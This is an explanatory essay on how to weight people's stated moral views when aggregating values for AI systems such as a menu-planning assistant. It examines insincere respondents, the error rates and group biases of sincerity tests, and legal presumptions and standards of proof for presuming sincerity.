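# Presuming moral views sincere: burden-of-proof rules, floor weights and content-based weighting in value aggregation

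## Weighting moral views and the problem of insincere respondents

Value weighting means deciding how much each person's moral view, or each moral theory, counts towards a collective decision. A public body weights values when it consults citizens on animal testing or assisted dying, and a company does so when it asks people how its AI system should handle a contested moral question. Some respondents may state a view they do not hold to get a result that suits them better, and whoever runs the exercise has to decide what to do about it.

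Suppose a company is building an AI system that plans menus for schools and hospitals and advises farms. It asks a panel of 100 people how much a farmed animal's suffering should count compared with the same amount of human suffering, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). The system will use the average. Ninety members answer honestly. Of these, 72 give answers that average 0.3, and the other 18, whose views are more unusual, average 0.8, so the ninety average 0.4. The last ten members work for poultry producers. Their honest answers would also average 0.4, but they all write 0, which lowers the panel's average to 0.36.

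AI research also addresses questions like the panel's. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on the values people intend, must explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses 26 questions on farming, wildlife management, research ethics and other subjects to test how language models reason about animal welfare. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores poorly. The British animal charity RSPCA has published the recommendations of a real citizens' assembly similar to the panel, though it covered animal welfare in general. Its members urged decision-makers to consider their collective voice. According to Participedia, it was the first such assembly in the charity's history.

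### Combining people and combining theories

If respondent *i* gives the answer *x*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the panel's result is Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ. The company gave everyone a weight of 1. A sincerity test is any procedure that reduces the weight of respondents judged not to hold the view they state, either to a fraction or to 0, which removes them.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, use the term "social aggregation" for combining people's answers in this way, merging divergent judgments or preferences from different individuals or groups. They distinguish it from moral aggregation, which happens within the evaluator's own reasoning. The evaluator, human or machine, combines the morally relevant features of an option (its consequences, the rights and duties it affects) into an overall assessment. An evaluator who is unsure which moral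 theory is correct must also combine the theories, which Baum and Slavkovik call uncertainty aggregation. This needs no respondents either, so "moral aggregation" in a wide sense covers it.

Their definition borrows the form of expected utility. Each pair of a possible context *c* and a theory *v* gets a probability, and the value of an option *a* is

*u*(*a*) = Σ Pr(*c*, *v*) · *v*(*a*, *c*).

Take a single known context and two theories. One counts hens' suffering heavily and has a probability of 0.3; the other counts only human interests and has 0.7. Recommending eggs from caged hens scores −10 on the first theory and +2 on the second, which gives 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6. Recommending barn eggs scores −2 and +1, which gives 0.1. The system recommends barn eggs, although the theory it thinks more likely prefers the cage, because the other theory has so much more at stake. (The sum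 makes sense only if the two theories' scores share a common scale, which is a large assumption.)

This calculation doesn't use survey answers, so respondents can't distort it directly by lying. But if the designer sets the probabilities by counting how many people profess each theory, the ten poultry employees can again influence the result by professing a view they don't hold. Their insincerity is then harder to notice, because the probabilities look like philosophical judgments.

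Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation moves moral choices without removing them, since somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how to weigh what they say. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts these design choices into standing (who counts), measurement (how the designer finds out what they value) and aggregation (how the values combine). He points out that society's aggregate values cannot settle these choices, because the choices determine what the aggregate will be. A rule about suspected liars is one such choice, because the company cannot put it to the panel without first deciding whether the ten may vote on it.

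### What a respondent is there for

How much an insincere answer matters depends on why the respondent has a say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the main reasons for letting the people an AI system affects, rather than experts, determine its values. These reasons have different implications when a respondent lies.

One reason is that people should not live under rules that others impose on them without justification. Nobody can prove which moral view is right, so giving everyone affected a say is supposed to provide the political justification that theory cannot. Steingrüber and Baum consider this the more promising approach when it rests on preventing illegitimate coercion, but they list several things its defenders have yet to show, including that an AI system's values can coerce its users. If the argument works,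 it also covers the poultry employees, who will live with the system and may lose their jobs through it even if they write 0 on a form. Their answer may even report their interests accurately, but mislabelled as a moral view. A company that consulted them only as affected people could reasonably reply that it will count the job losses, and that they should raise them openly.

Another reason is that respondents' answers are evidence. Respondents may know better than experts what is good for them, and a large group may be better than a small one at finding out what is right. The second claim is usually supported by Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to pick the correct one of two options, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the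 time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If ten of them instead vote for the wrong option because they benefit from it, the other 91 must produce 51 correct votes, and the chance of a correct majority falls to about 81 per cent. The insincere answers are worse than useless here because they carry no information about what the respondents judge right and all favour the same wrong option.

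Steingrüber and Baum put little trust in the theorem. Its assumptions almost never hold in practice, although weaker versions exist, and it presupposes that a moral question has an objectively correct answer, which is part of what people are uncertain about. Sincerity would not guarantee a good answer either. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) warns that if present attitudes to animals are wrong, an AI system that reproduces them risks entrenching them.

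The respondents' role as evidence also matters more in the animal panel, because the hens are the most affected party and cannot fill in the form. On the hens' side of the question, the respondents serve only as evidence about what hens are owed.

### Professed views, sincere views and motives

A professed view is the moral view a respondent states, and it is sincere if the respondent holds it. Courts that apply the right to freedom of religion or belief have long had to distinguish sincere claims of belief from insincere ones, and legal writing on the subject identifies three ways to be insincere. All three also apply to moral views.

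The belief system itself may be fake. A trade association might invent "reciprocal husbandry", a doctrine on which hens consent to the cage by accepting feed, and send members to profess it although nobody believes it. Parody is another example. A panellist who solemnly demands equal weight for houseplants probably thinks the panel is silly and doesn't believe houseplants deserve that weight. An invented doctrine can stop being fake if people come to believe it, whatever its inventor intended.

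Probably more often, respondents pretend to hold a view that other people hold sincerely. Many people have sincerely believed that animals have no moral claims of their own, and the poultry employees are pretending to agree with them. A campaigner who thinks 0.6 is right but writes 1 to raise the average is doing much the same thing in the opposite direction.

The last kind is the fake practice, where the respondent holds the view but lies about what it requires. Suppose the owner of a plant-based sausage company believes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. She tells the panel that her ethics obliges the menu system to recommend her brand over its competitors, but she doesn't believe that it does.

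In each of these cases the respondent has an ulterior motive, a reason for professing the view other than holding it. But having something to gain from a view does not make someone a liar. A sheep farmer may believe, after much thought, that careful farming does animals no wrong, and may also make a living from it. His view is sincere even though his motives are mixed. He would be insincere only if the living were his whole reason for professing the view. That is a fact about his state of mind, which an investigator can only infer. The absence of a motive is more informative, because there is little reason to suspect pretence when a respondent has nothing to gain. On the question of animals, though, almost everyone has some stake. Anyone who likes cheap chicken gains a little from a low number, so a rule that disqualified people for having a motive would exclude most of the panel.

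### Why the incentive to lie does not go away

A procedure in which no one gains by lying would remove the need to identify who is lying, but there are limits to how far this can be achieved. Seth Baum treats tactical voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get a better outcome, as one of many forms of manipulation. He notes that results by Gibbard and Satterthwaite in the 1970s show that the incentive to vote tactically is unavoidable under common conditions.

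Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the point to a standard way of training AI systems, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Existing methods generally assume that these comparisons are honest. The paper proves that, for one such method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller overstates a preference about some feature that nobody, including the labeller, really cares about, and this gives them influence over everything else.

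If the method is made strategyproof, so that honesty is always a labeller's best strategy, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result implies that it must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, with *k* labellers, it achieves at most 1/*k* of the welfare that the best policy would bring, or one hundredth for a panel of 100. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise based on medians, which is approximately strategyproof if the space of possible policies has a suitable shape and each labeller's data cover it well. Medians would help the animal panel too, since ten zeros move a median much less than they can move an average. But this compromise reduces the effect of lies without fully preventing them, so the question of what to do about a suspected liar remains.

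### Two ways to get a respondent wrong

Wrongful exclusion means rejecting or down-weighting someone who is sincere. Wrongful inclusion means giving full weight to someone who is insincere.

A flood of public comments in California shows how a consultation can risk both at once. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported that CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, generated more than 20,000 comments against a proposed fee on gas water heaters and furnaces. The air board usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. When its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed commenters, at least three said they had not written to the board. Agency insiders thought the flood almost certainly influenced the board's vote to reject the rules, though one board member gave the cost to households as her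 reason.

A comment whose supposed author never wrote it is a different kind of deception from the poultry employees' zeros, because there is no respondent behind it. Yet three denials in a small sample are weak evidence about the other messages, some of which presumably came from residents who disliked the fee and used software to write their letters. Discarding all the messages would exclude the fabrications, but also those residents' views.

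Most sincerity tests involve a trade-off between accepting liars and rejecting sincere people, whatever kind of evidence they use. A test in effect gives each respondent a suspicion score and rejects those above a cut-off. Because the two groups' scores overlap, lowering the cut-off rejects more of both groups, and raising it accepts more of both. Only better evidence, which separates the groups' scores more clearly, can reduce both errors.

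Suppose a lenient test removes four of the ten poultry employees on the animal panel and two of the 18 honest members with unusual views, while a strict test removes eight of the ten employees and 18 honest members. These figures are invented, and how often real tests err, and against whom, is an empirical question. The honest result is still 0.40.

| Procedure | Sincere members kept | Insincere members kept | Panel's average |
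|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 90 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Lenient test | 88 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Strict test, errors fall at random | 72 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Strict test, errors fall on the 18 unusual members | 72 | 2 | 0.29 |

The strict test brings the average close to the truth if its mistakes are unrelated to what people think. If its mistakes fall on people with unusual views, it distorts the result more than the liars did. Even when the average is nearly right, the test denies 18 honest people a say, which matters a great deal if respondents are included because the system affects them.

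Three safeguards address this danger. A presumption of sincerity treats a professed view as sincerely held until evidence of a specified strength shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on whoever doubts it. A floor weight guarantees every respondent a minimum weight, however strongly their sincerity is doubted. Content weighting weights a moral theory by the reasons for and against it, regardless of who holds it.

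## How often sincerity tests err, and against whom

All three safeguards let some pretenders through, so a panel has reason to adopt them only if sincerity tests make serious mistakes. Tests make such mistakes for three reasons. A test may be poor at telling sincere people from pretenders in general. It may work tolerably for most people but badly for a particular group. Or a view may have so few sincere holders that a handful of pretenders make up a large share of everyone who professes it. Better technique can reduce general inaccuracy, but it may not narrow the gap between groups, and no test can change how few people sincerely hold a view.

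### Judging by manner

American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour when deciding whether to believe the testimony. Someone interviewing a citizens' panel in person would probably consider demeanour too, even without being told to.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents on how well people detect lies. In total, 24,483 judges tried to tell whether 4,435 other people were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, didn't know the speakers, and met or watched them only briefly. They classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements, so they mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies.

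A judge is only slightly more likely to say "lying" after a lie (47 per cent) than after the truth (39 per cent). Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are pretending, and interviewers with these error rates assess everyone. They would accuse 47 pretenders and 351 sincere people. An accused respondent would therefore have about a 12 per cent chance of being a pretender, up from 10 per cent before the interview.

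That calculation may overstate how many people real interviewers would accuse. Lies usually make up half the statements in these experiments, and judges who expect few liars would presumably accuse fewer people. More trusting interviewers would also miss more pretenders. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, considering both the even split between lies and truths and people's general tendency to believe what they hear.

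Bond and DePaulo argue against concluding that people have no ability to detect lies. The average ability, measured relative to how much judges differ from one another, is middling among the effects studied in social psychology, at roughly the 60th percentile. But a real ability can still be far too weak to use in deciding whose answers count.

Hiring better judges seems unlikely to help. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of individual judges' scores rather than averages. The best judge scored about 75 per cent, no higher than the top score would have been if every judge had guessed, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

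*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) discusses one proposed explanation, that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave. People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are anxious to be believed. In a sincerity test, a respondent who cares a great deal about caged hens, and who knows that the interviewer doubts it, may therefore look more like a liar because she cares.

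Researchers can score these judgments because they know who lied. The organisers of a moral survey don't know this about their respondents, so they couldn't easily find out whether their own interviewers do better than 54 per cent, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they would.

### Who looks dishonest

These errors are unlikely to be random, because some honest people fit the stereotype of a liar much better than others. Autistic people tend to make less eye contact, and some make repetitive movements. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, tested whether such behaviours make honest autistic adults look deceptive.

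Researchers told 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults not to take $20 from an envelope and to answer all questions truthfully, then left them one at a time in a room with the envelope. An interviewer then questioned them on video about whether they had taken the money. All 59 truthfully said no. Online, 713 people each watched one video and rated how deceptive the speaker seemed on a scale from 2 to 12.

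The autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33). The researchers then asked the viewers to suppose that the speaker was autistic and rate the same video again. The gap shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Eye contact and fidgeting did not explain the gap, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected. The autistic speakers looked away 35 per cent of the time and the others 29 per cent, a difference too small to establish with 59 people, and none of the coded behaviours accounted for the ratings. Viewers may have been reacting to a general impression that the coding missed. If so, training interviewers to ignore eye contact wouldn't remove the bias. Telling them about the diagnosis might, but then autistic respondents, unlike the rest of the panel, would have to disclose a diagnosis to be believed.

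The study's non-autistic speakers were all university students, while the autistic speakers came from a research database and a psychology practice, so the groups may have differed in ways other than autism. Lim and colleagues also cite a contrary 2019 finding by Maras, Crane and others that mock jurors considered autistic witnesses just as credible as non-autistic ones. Those witnesses were recounting a simulated first-aid incident, with no back-and-forth questioning and no apparent reason to lie, and Lim and colleagues suggest that this setting explains the different result. If they are right, the bias appears when viewers have grounds for suspicion, as they would in an interview meant to catch pretenders.

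Judging people only by what they say might not help. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, Bagnall, Cadman and colleagues (2023) had 32 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults take part in a virtual burglary, in either an innocent or a guilty role, and then interviewed them as mock police suspects. Among the innocent participants, autistic adults gave fewer details that supported their innocence than non-autistic adults did. An interviewer who read only the transcripts might still underrate their credibility.

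Psychologists have proposed that people look for an explanation when someone behaves unexpectedly, and that deception is one that comes readily to mind. This would explain why the gap was smaller once viewers had autism as an alternative explanation. It would also predict more suspicion of people who hesitate because they are speaking a second language (8 per cent of the viewers who rated deception mentioned hesitation), or who grew up with different customs about eye contact. But these autism experiments did not vary language or race, and a bias against one group is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of a bias about another. For example, a judge who is anxious not to seem prejudiced might go out of their way to believe a speaker from a racial minority.

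### Answers that change from week to week

A consistency test relies on people's answers rather than their manner. The organisers ask the same question twice and treat a changed answer as a sign that the respondent never held the view. To know how many sincere people would fail, they need to know how often people's answers to moral questions change anyway.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. Participants rated each proposed action from 1 (definitely do it) to 7 (definitely don't). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again with only the characters' names changed.

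About half the ratings moved. On average, 14 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person went from favouring the action to opposing it, or the reverse. This share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across dilemmas, and the average reversal covered more than half the scale. Over the six dilemmas, 54 per cent of participants reversed themselves at least once. A panel that removed anyone who contradicted an earlier answer would have lost all of them, while one that removed people only at their third reversal would have lost about 5 per cent of participants.

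Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session to check whether people had changed their answers for good reasons after thinking the dilemmas over. Those who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again, which would be unexpected if they had reached a considered view. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds.

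Carelessness is another possible explanation, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people may not take hypothetical dilemmas as seriously as real ones. But there is some evidence against it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated. The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people, who almost always stuck to their choice when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. In the three contested cases, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time in all the repeated cases.

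The wavering answers took longer than the steady ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one contested case. They were also more common when a participant's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Both results suggest that people waver because they find the choice hard. The sample was small. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for this study and excluded 30 from the analysis because they answered too few questions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated the basic design with a starting sample of 1,410 people and again found steadier answers to some cases than to others.

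A more sophisticated test might fit a statistical model to each person's answers and look for changes in the model. Boerstler and colleagues tried something similar. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one standard type of model, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with about 73 per cent for models of different people. The researchers also trained models on answers generated from a fixed rule. Even these models' predictions matched only 89 per cent of the time, presumably because 60 answers are too few to identify the rule precisely. A low score on such a test can therefore come from the modelling as well as from the respondent.

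None of these experiments included people who were pretending, so they show how often a consistency test would wrongly flag sincere people, but not how many pretenders it would catch. It may catch few, because a poultry employee who has decided to write 0 can easily write it again next week, while a sincere panellist who finds both sides persuasive may write 0.3 one week and 0.5 the next. A reversal on an easy question would be stronger evidence of pretending, since sincere people seldom reverse themselves on those, but organisations don't usually convene panels on easy questions.

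### Attention checks and machine respondents

Survey researchers routinely screen for attention, for example by telling respondents to tick a particular box or, as Lim and colleagues did, to spell "WORLD" backwards. These checks remove many people. Lim and colleagues excluded 316 of 1,726 viewers (18 per cent), and *Moral Change or Noise?* excluded 183 of 1,410 participants (13 per cent).

Failing an attention check may be poor evidence that a person is insincere. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's sample, 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second session failed the check, although they had passed one the week before. Of the 262 who returned for the third session after passing twice, another 21 failed. These people were probably tired or distracted that day, since it is hard to believe that a fifth of the returning participants became insincere within a week. Dropping them makes sense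 for an experimenter who wants clean data, but a public consultation that did the same would deny people a say because of a temporary lapse in attention.

These studies don't establish whether the people they excluded held different moral views from the rest, so the checks may not bias the balance of opinion. Any bias probably depends on the check, since spelling a word backwards is harder for someone with dyslexia or limited English, while following an instruction to tick box B takes little more than reading it.

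Attention checks also depend on coherent answers coming from humans. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys, and it passed nearly all the quality checks over thousands of trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Such checks can apparently accept a program's answers while rejecting those of a distracted parent.

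Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and several follow-up papers overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. (One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal they submitted the reply to rejected it.) They are right at least that showing an agent can pass the checks does not show how many agents are answering real surveys. The risk is small for a panel that recruits its members by post and meets them in a hall, but much larger for an open web form on a contested question, like the Californian consultation on gas heaters.

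Screening out machine-written prose would also reject some sincere participants, because real people use language models too. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines people who use them to answer open-ended survey questions. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph may believe everything in it. People who write with difficulty, or in a second language, have the most reason to ask, so a filter for machine-like text would probably flag them wrongly most often.

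### Filtering out annotators who disagree

Companies that build AI systems pay annotators to label data, for example by deciding whether a comment is hateful. Some annotators click through without reading. A common way to remove these spammers is to compare everyone's labels and drop the annotators whose labels look unusual.

On questions of judgment, though, honest annotators disagree a lot. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement on two well-known datasets as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.27 for labels of the emotions in a text and 0.46 for labels of hate speech. When agreement is this low, dissent is weak evidence that a person isn't doing the job properly.

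*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three kinds of spam filter on fairly subjective labelling tasks. The spammers often answered less randomly than honest annotators, contrary to the assumption behind these filters, which flag unusual labelling. Most spammers had a similar spread of labels to good annotators, and the few whom the filters could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Filtering could therefore remove honest annotators with minority opinions instead of spammers.

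This is close to the worst possible result for a sincerity test, because pretenders who copy the most common answers pass while sincere people who disagree with most others risk being rejected. The filtered data will then look more consistent than the raw data, which an organiser could easily mistake for better quality.

*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a statistical model that allows different groups of annotators to have different correct answers. In tests where each annotator's true competence was known, the model's estimates correlated with it at 0.81 and were about as accurate for minority annotators as for the majority. Other methods got the minority's answer wrong more often as the two groups disagreed more. A company that relied on one of those methods could mistake good annotators who disagreed for bad ones.

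But the model needs several members of the minority to label the same item. With too few, it can't distinguish a real difference of opinion from spam. It therefore suits disagreements between large social groups but does little for the only person on a panel who thinks insects matter as much as mammals.

### Rare views and mischievous responders

Pretenders who make up 1 per cent of a large survey barely affect its overall average, but they can swamp the answers of a small group within it. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) studies this problem in anonymous surveys of teenagers, where mischievous responders give extreme and potentially untruthful answers to several questions, apparently because they find it funny. In MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014), a pupil from Ohio said that some classmates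 joked around while filling in a school questionnaire and later admitted making up answers.

A pupil who answers a survey mischievously might claim to be gay, blind and a parent of several children, and also to take cocaine. The false answer then raises the rate of cocaine use reported for gay teenagers. AERA's *Study* (2014), a press release from the American Educational Research Association, reports that potentially mischievous responders widened the gap in reported recent cocaine or crack use between heterosexual pupils and lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) pupils from 4 percentage points to 12.

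Robinson-Cimpian counts how many unusual answers each pupil gives, then compares the results with and without the pupils who give many. In one survey, the University of Illinois reported, more than 25 per cent of pupils who described themselves as transgender said they frequently considered suicide. When he removed everyone with three or more unusual answers, who made up less than 2 per cent of participants, the figure fell below 1 per cent.

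A fall that large might mean that nearly all the alarming answers were jokes, or that the screen removed the transgender pupils who were in most trouble. Robinson-Cimpian points out that only 1 per cent of pupils with more moderate answers said they were LGBQ, which the University of Illinois News Bureau described as closer to population estimates. That supports the first explanation, but the percentage would also be somewhat lower in this group if LGBQ pupils really did have more unusual lives.

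In *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, Phillips, Felt and colleagues raise this objection to later versions of the method. One screener included questions about pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school, and other research links all three to being a sexual minority. An honest pupil from that minority is therefore more likely to look like a prankster. They also call the cut-off arbitrary, and note that nobody had asked the suspected pranksters why they answered as they did. Confusing questions, poor reading, fatigue and data-entry mistakes can also produce strange answers. A smaller gap between groups after screening is evidence that the screening worked only if the true gap is already known to be small.

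They don't reject all screening, and two of them had published with Cimpian on the subject. They recommend simple attention checks with one correct answer and no connection to a pupil's sexuality, and they cite earlier work that screened for mischief without using questions related to minority status. AERA also concedes in its release that the method will mistake some honest pupils for mischievous ones.

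Later results are mixed. Cimpian found in national data that many estimates of LGBQ risk may be too high (Medical Xpress, 2018). But according to Phillips and colleagues, the gaps changed significantly only after that analysis removed 10 to 20 per cent of the data, far more than in the suicide example. In a talk summary from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, Cimpian says that invalid answers inflate some gaps and do not affect others. The effect is stronger among boys and for rare behaviour such as heroin use, and the estimates depend on how invalid answers are detected.

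The arithmetic behind the problem applies to moral views as well. If a share *p* of respondents sincerely hold a view and a share *q* of everyone else pretends to hold it, then pretenders make up

*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*))

of those who profess it. The table takes 10,000 respondents and a *q* of 1 per cent. Its last column assumes a fairly good test, which rejects 80 per cent of pretenders and 10 per cent of sincere people.

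| Sincere holders | Pretenders | Pretenders among professed holders | Sincere people among those the test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 58% |
| 100 | 99 | 50% | 11% |

When half the population holds a view, almost everyone this test rejects is sincere, and the organisers would do better not to use it. When 1 per cent hold the view, most of the people the test rejects are only pretending to hold it. On these assumptions, there is more reason to doubt someone who professes a rare view, even though the people who hold it are no less honest than anyone else.

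This result depends on the test being as accurate for holders of the rare view as for everyone else. Suppose first that the test is inaccurate for everyone, with the error rates that Bond and DePaulo found. It would reject 39 of the 100 sincere holders and leave 61 of them alongside about 52 pretenders, so pretenders would still make up 46 per cent of the group. Now suppose the organisers have the better test again, but it counts unusual answers as evidence of insincerity and so rejects half of the rare view's sincere holders. It would remove most of the pretenders, but also 50 of the 100 sincere holders. The organisers would probably not notice, because the rate of wrongful exclusion across the whole survey would rise only from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent.

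## The presumption of sincerity and the arguments for it

Because sincerity tests are unreliable, an organiser can use a presumption to decide in advance how to treat doubtful answers. The animal panel has to produce a number, and both including and excluding someone affect it, so the organiser can't avoid the choice.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed these rules in "On Presumption" (1983). A presumption is an instruction to someone who has to act. Given one fact, they should proceed as if a second were true, unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe it isn't. Courts have long applied such a rule to missing people, treating them as dead after seven years without news so that their families can settle the estate. In a moral survey, the first fact is that the respondent has stated a view, and the second is that the respondent holds it.

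The rule makes no claim about what is likely. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, quote Ullmann-Margalit's remark that presumption rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". The organiser concludes only that the respondent is presumably sincere, and can act on that while privately doubting it. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop whose account modern ones usually start from, also denied that a presumption means a preponderance of probability. He took it to mean that a claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. A journalist writing about the panel doesn't have to decide whose answers count, and so can suspend judgment.

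Presuming everyone insincere would end deliberation as well as presuming everyone sincere, so the need to decide can't justify choosing one over the other. Ullmann-Margalit therefore requires a separate justification for each presumption, which may be epistemic, moral or procedural. In *Reasoning Practically*, Ullmann-Margalit (2000) defends a presumption in favour of gathering more information on the grounds that following it should serve people's goals better in the long run than following the opposite presumption or weighing each case afresh. A presumption of sincerity could pass that test and still be wrong about particular people.

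### Burdens and standards of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to present some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. The usual civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some cases require clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate standard.

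A presumption can shift the burden of producing evidence without shifting the burden of persuasion, and in American federal civil cases it does so by default. If the animal panel worked this way, the company would have to produce some evidence that a poultry employee who wrote 0 was insincere, such as a suspicious email. The employee would then have to persuade the company that the 0 was sincere. A promise to presume sincerity therefore commits an organiser to rather little until the organiser says who bears the burden of persuasion and what the standard of proof is. To protect respondents in doubtful cases, the organiser has to keep the burden of persuasion on the doubter throughout.

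Automatic acceptance goes further, because no evidence can defeat it. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against leaders of a religious movement who claimed to heal the sick, the Supreme Court held that courts may not judge whether religious beliefs are true. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, would also have barred them from judging whether people sincerely hold those beliefs. A panel run on his principle would have to count an answer even if the respondent admitted in writing that they did not believe it.

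Requiring respondents to prove their sincerity has the opposite effect. In *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, Chapman (2017) explains that an American who seeks a religious exemption from a law must usually prove sincerity by a preponderance of the evidence, and he defends that rule. The rule is milder in practice than it sounds, because some evidence of sincerity is enough if the other side doesn't contest the point, and courts generally give claimants the benefit of the doubt before trial.

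Members of a moral panel would often have trouble meeting even this standard. A vegan might produce years of shopping receipts, but someone who thinks caged hens suffer terribly and still buys the eggs may be sincere yet have little evidence beyond their own statement.

### American prisons and workplaces

American prisoners have a statutory right to religious accommodations such as kosher meals, unless the prison has a compelling reason to refuse. Prisons may check whether a request is sincere. Moustafa (2014), in *The Right to Free Exercise of Religion in Prisons*, argues that they often do this badly, for example by demanding physical proof of faith. Some courts, by contrast, hardly examine sincerity.

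Moustafa's alternative builds on an earlier law-review article and borrows from the Supreme Court's treatment of conscientious objectors. As Moustafa reads *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the Court presumed that a man who refused military service was sincere unless the facts suggested otherwise. But it ruled against him because he had contradicted himself when claiming different exemptions.

Under the proposal, a prisoner establishes the presumption just by stating the request, the belief behind it and the connection between them. A prison that doubts the prisoner must then bring affirmative evidence of insincerity, and must let the prisoner answer before it withdraws the accommodation. If the dispute continues, a court weighs all the circumstances and resolves disputed facts in favour of sincerity.

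This procedure would suit a citizens' panel quite well, because honest respondents would have to do little and the chance to reply could expose a misunderstanding before anyone loses their say. But Moustafa doesn't specify a standard of proof, requiring only that the evidence be strong enough to overcome the presumption. Two courts could therefore follow the same procedure and require very different amounts of evidence.

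The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, recommends a similar approach to employers. In its January 2021 guidance, it advises them to ordinarily assume that a request for a religious accommodation is sincere, and to ask for more information only if they have an objective basis for doubt. This presumption applies when the employer handles the request. If the employer refuses and the employee sues, the employee bears the burden of proving sincerity, as Chapman notes.

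### From costs to a standard of proof

One way to choose the standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *E* be the cost of wrongful exclusion, *I* the cost of wrongful inclusion, and *p* the probability that a respondent is insincere, given everything the organiser knows. Excluding the respondent has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, because it does harm only if they are sincere. Including them has an expected cost of *pI*. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when *pI* > (1 − *p*)*E*, which rearranges to

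*p* > *E*/(*E* + *I*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which corresponds to the preponderance standard. If wrongful exclusion is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent. William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91 per cent.

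An 80 per cent threshold is more demanding than it may seem. Suppose 1,000 people profess a view and 50 of them are insincere. A test that flags 80 per cent of the insincere and 20 per cent of the sincere would flag 40 insincere people and 190 sincere ones. The probability that a flagged person is insincere would be 40/230, or about 17 per cent.

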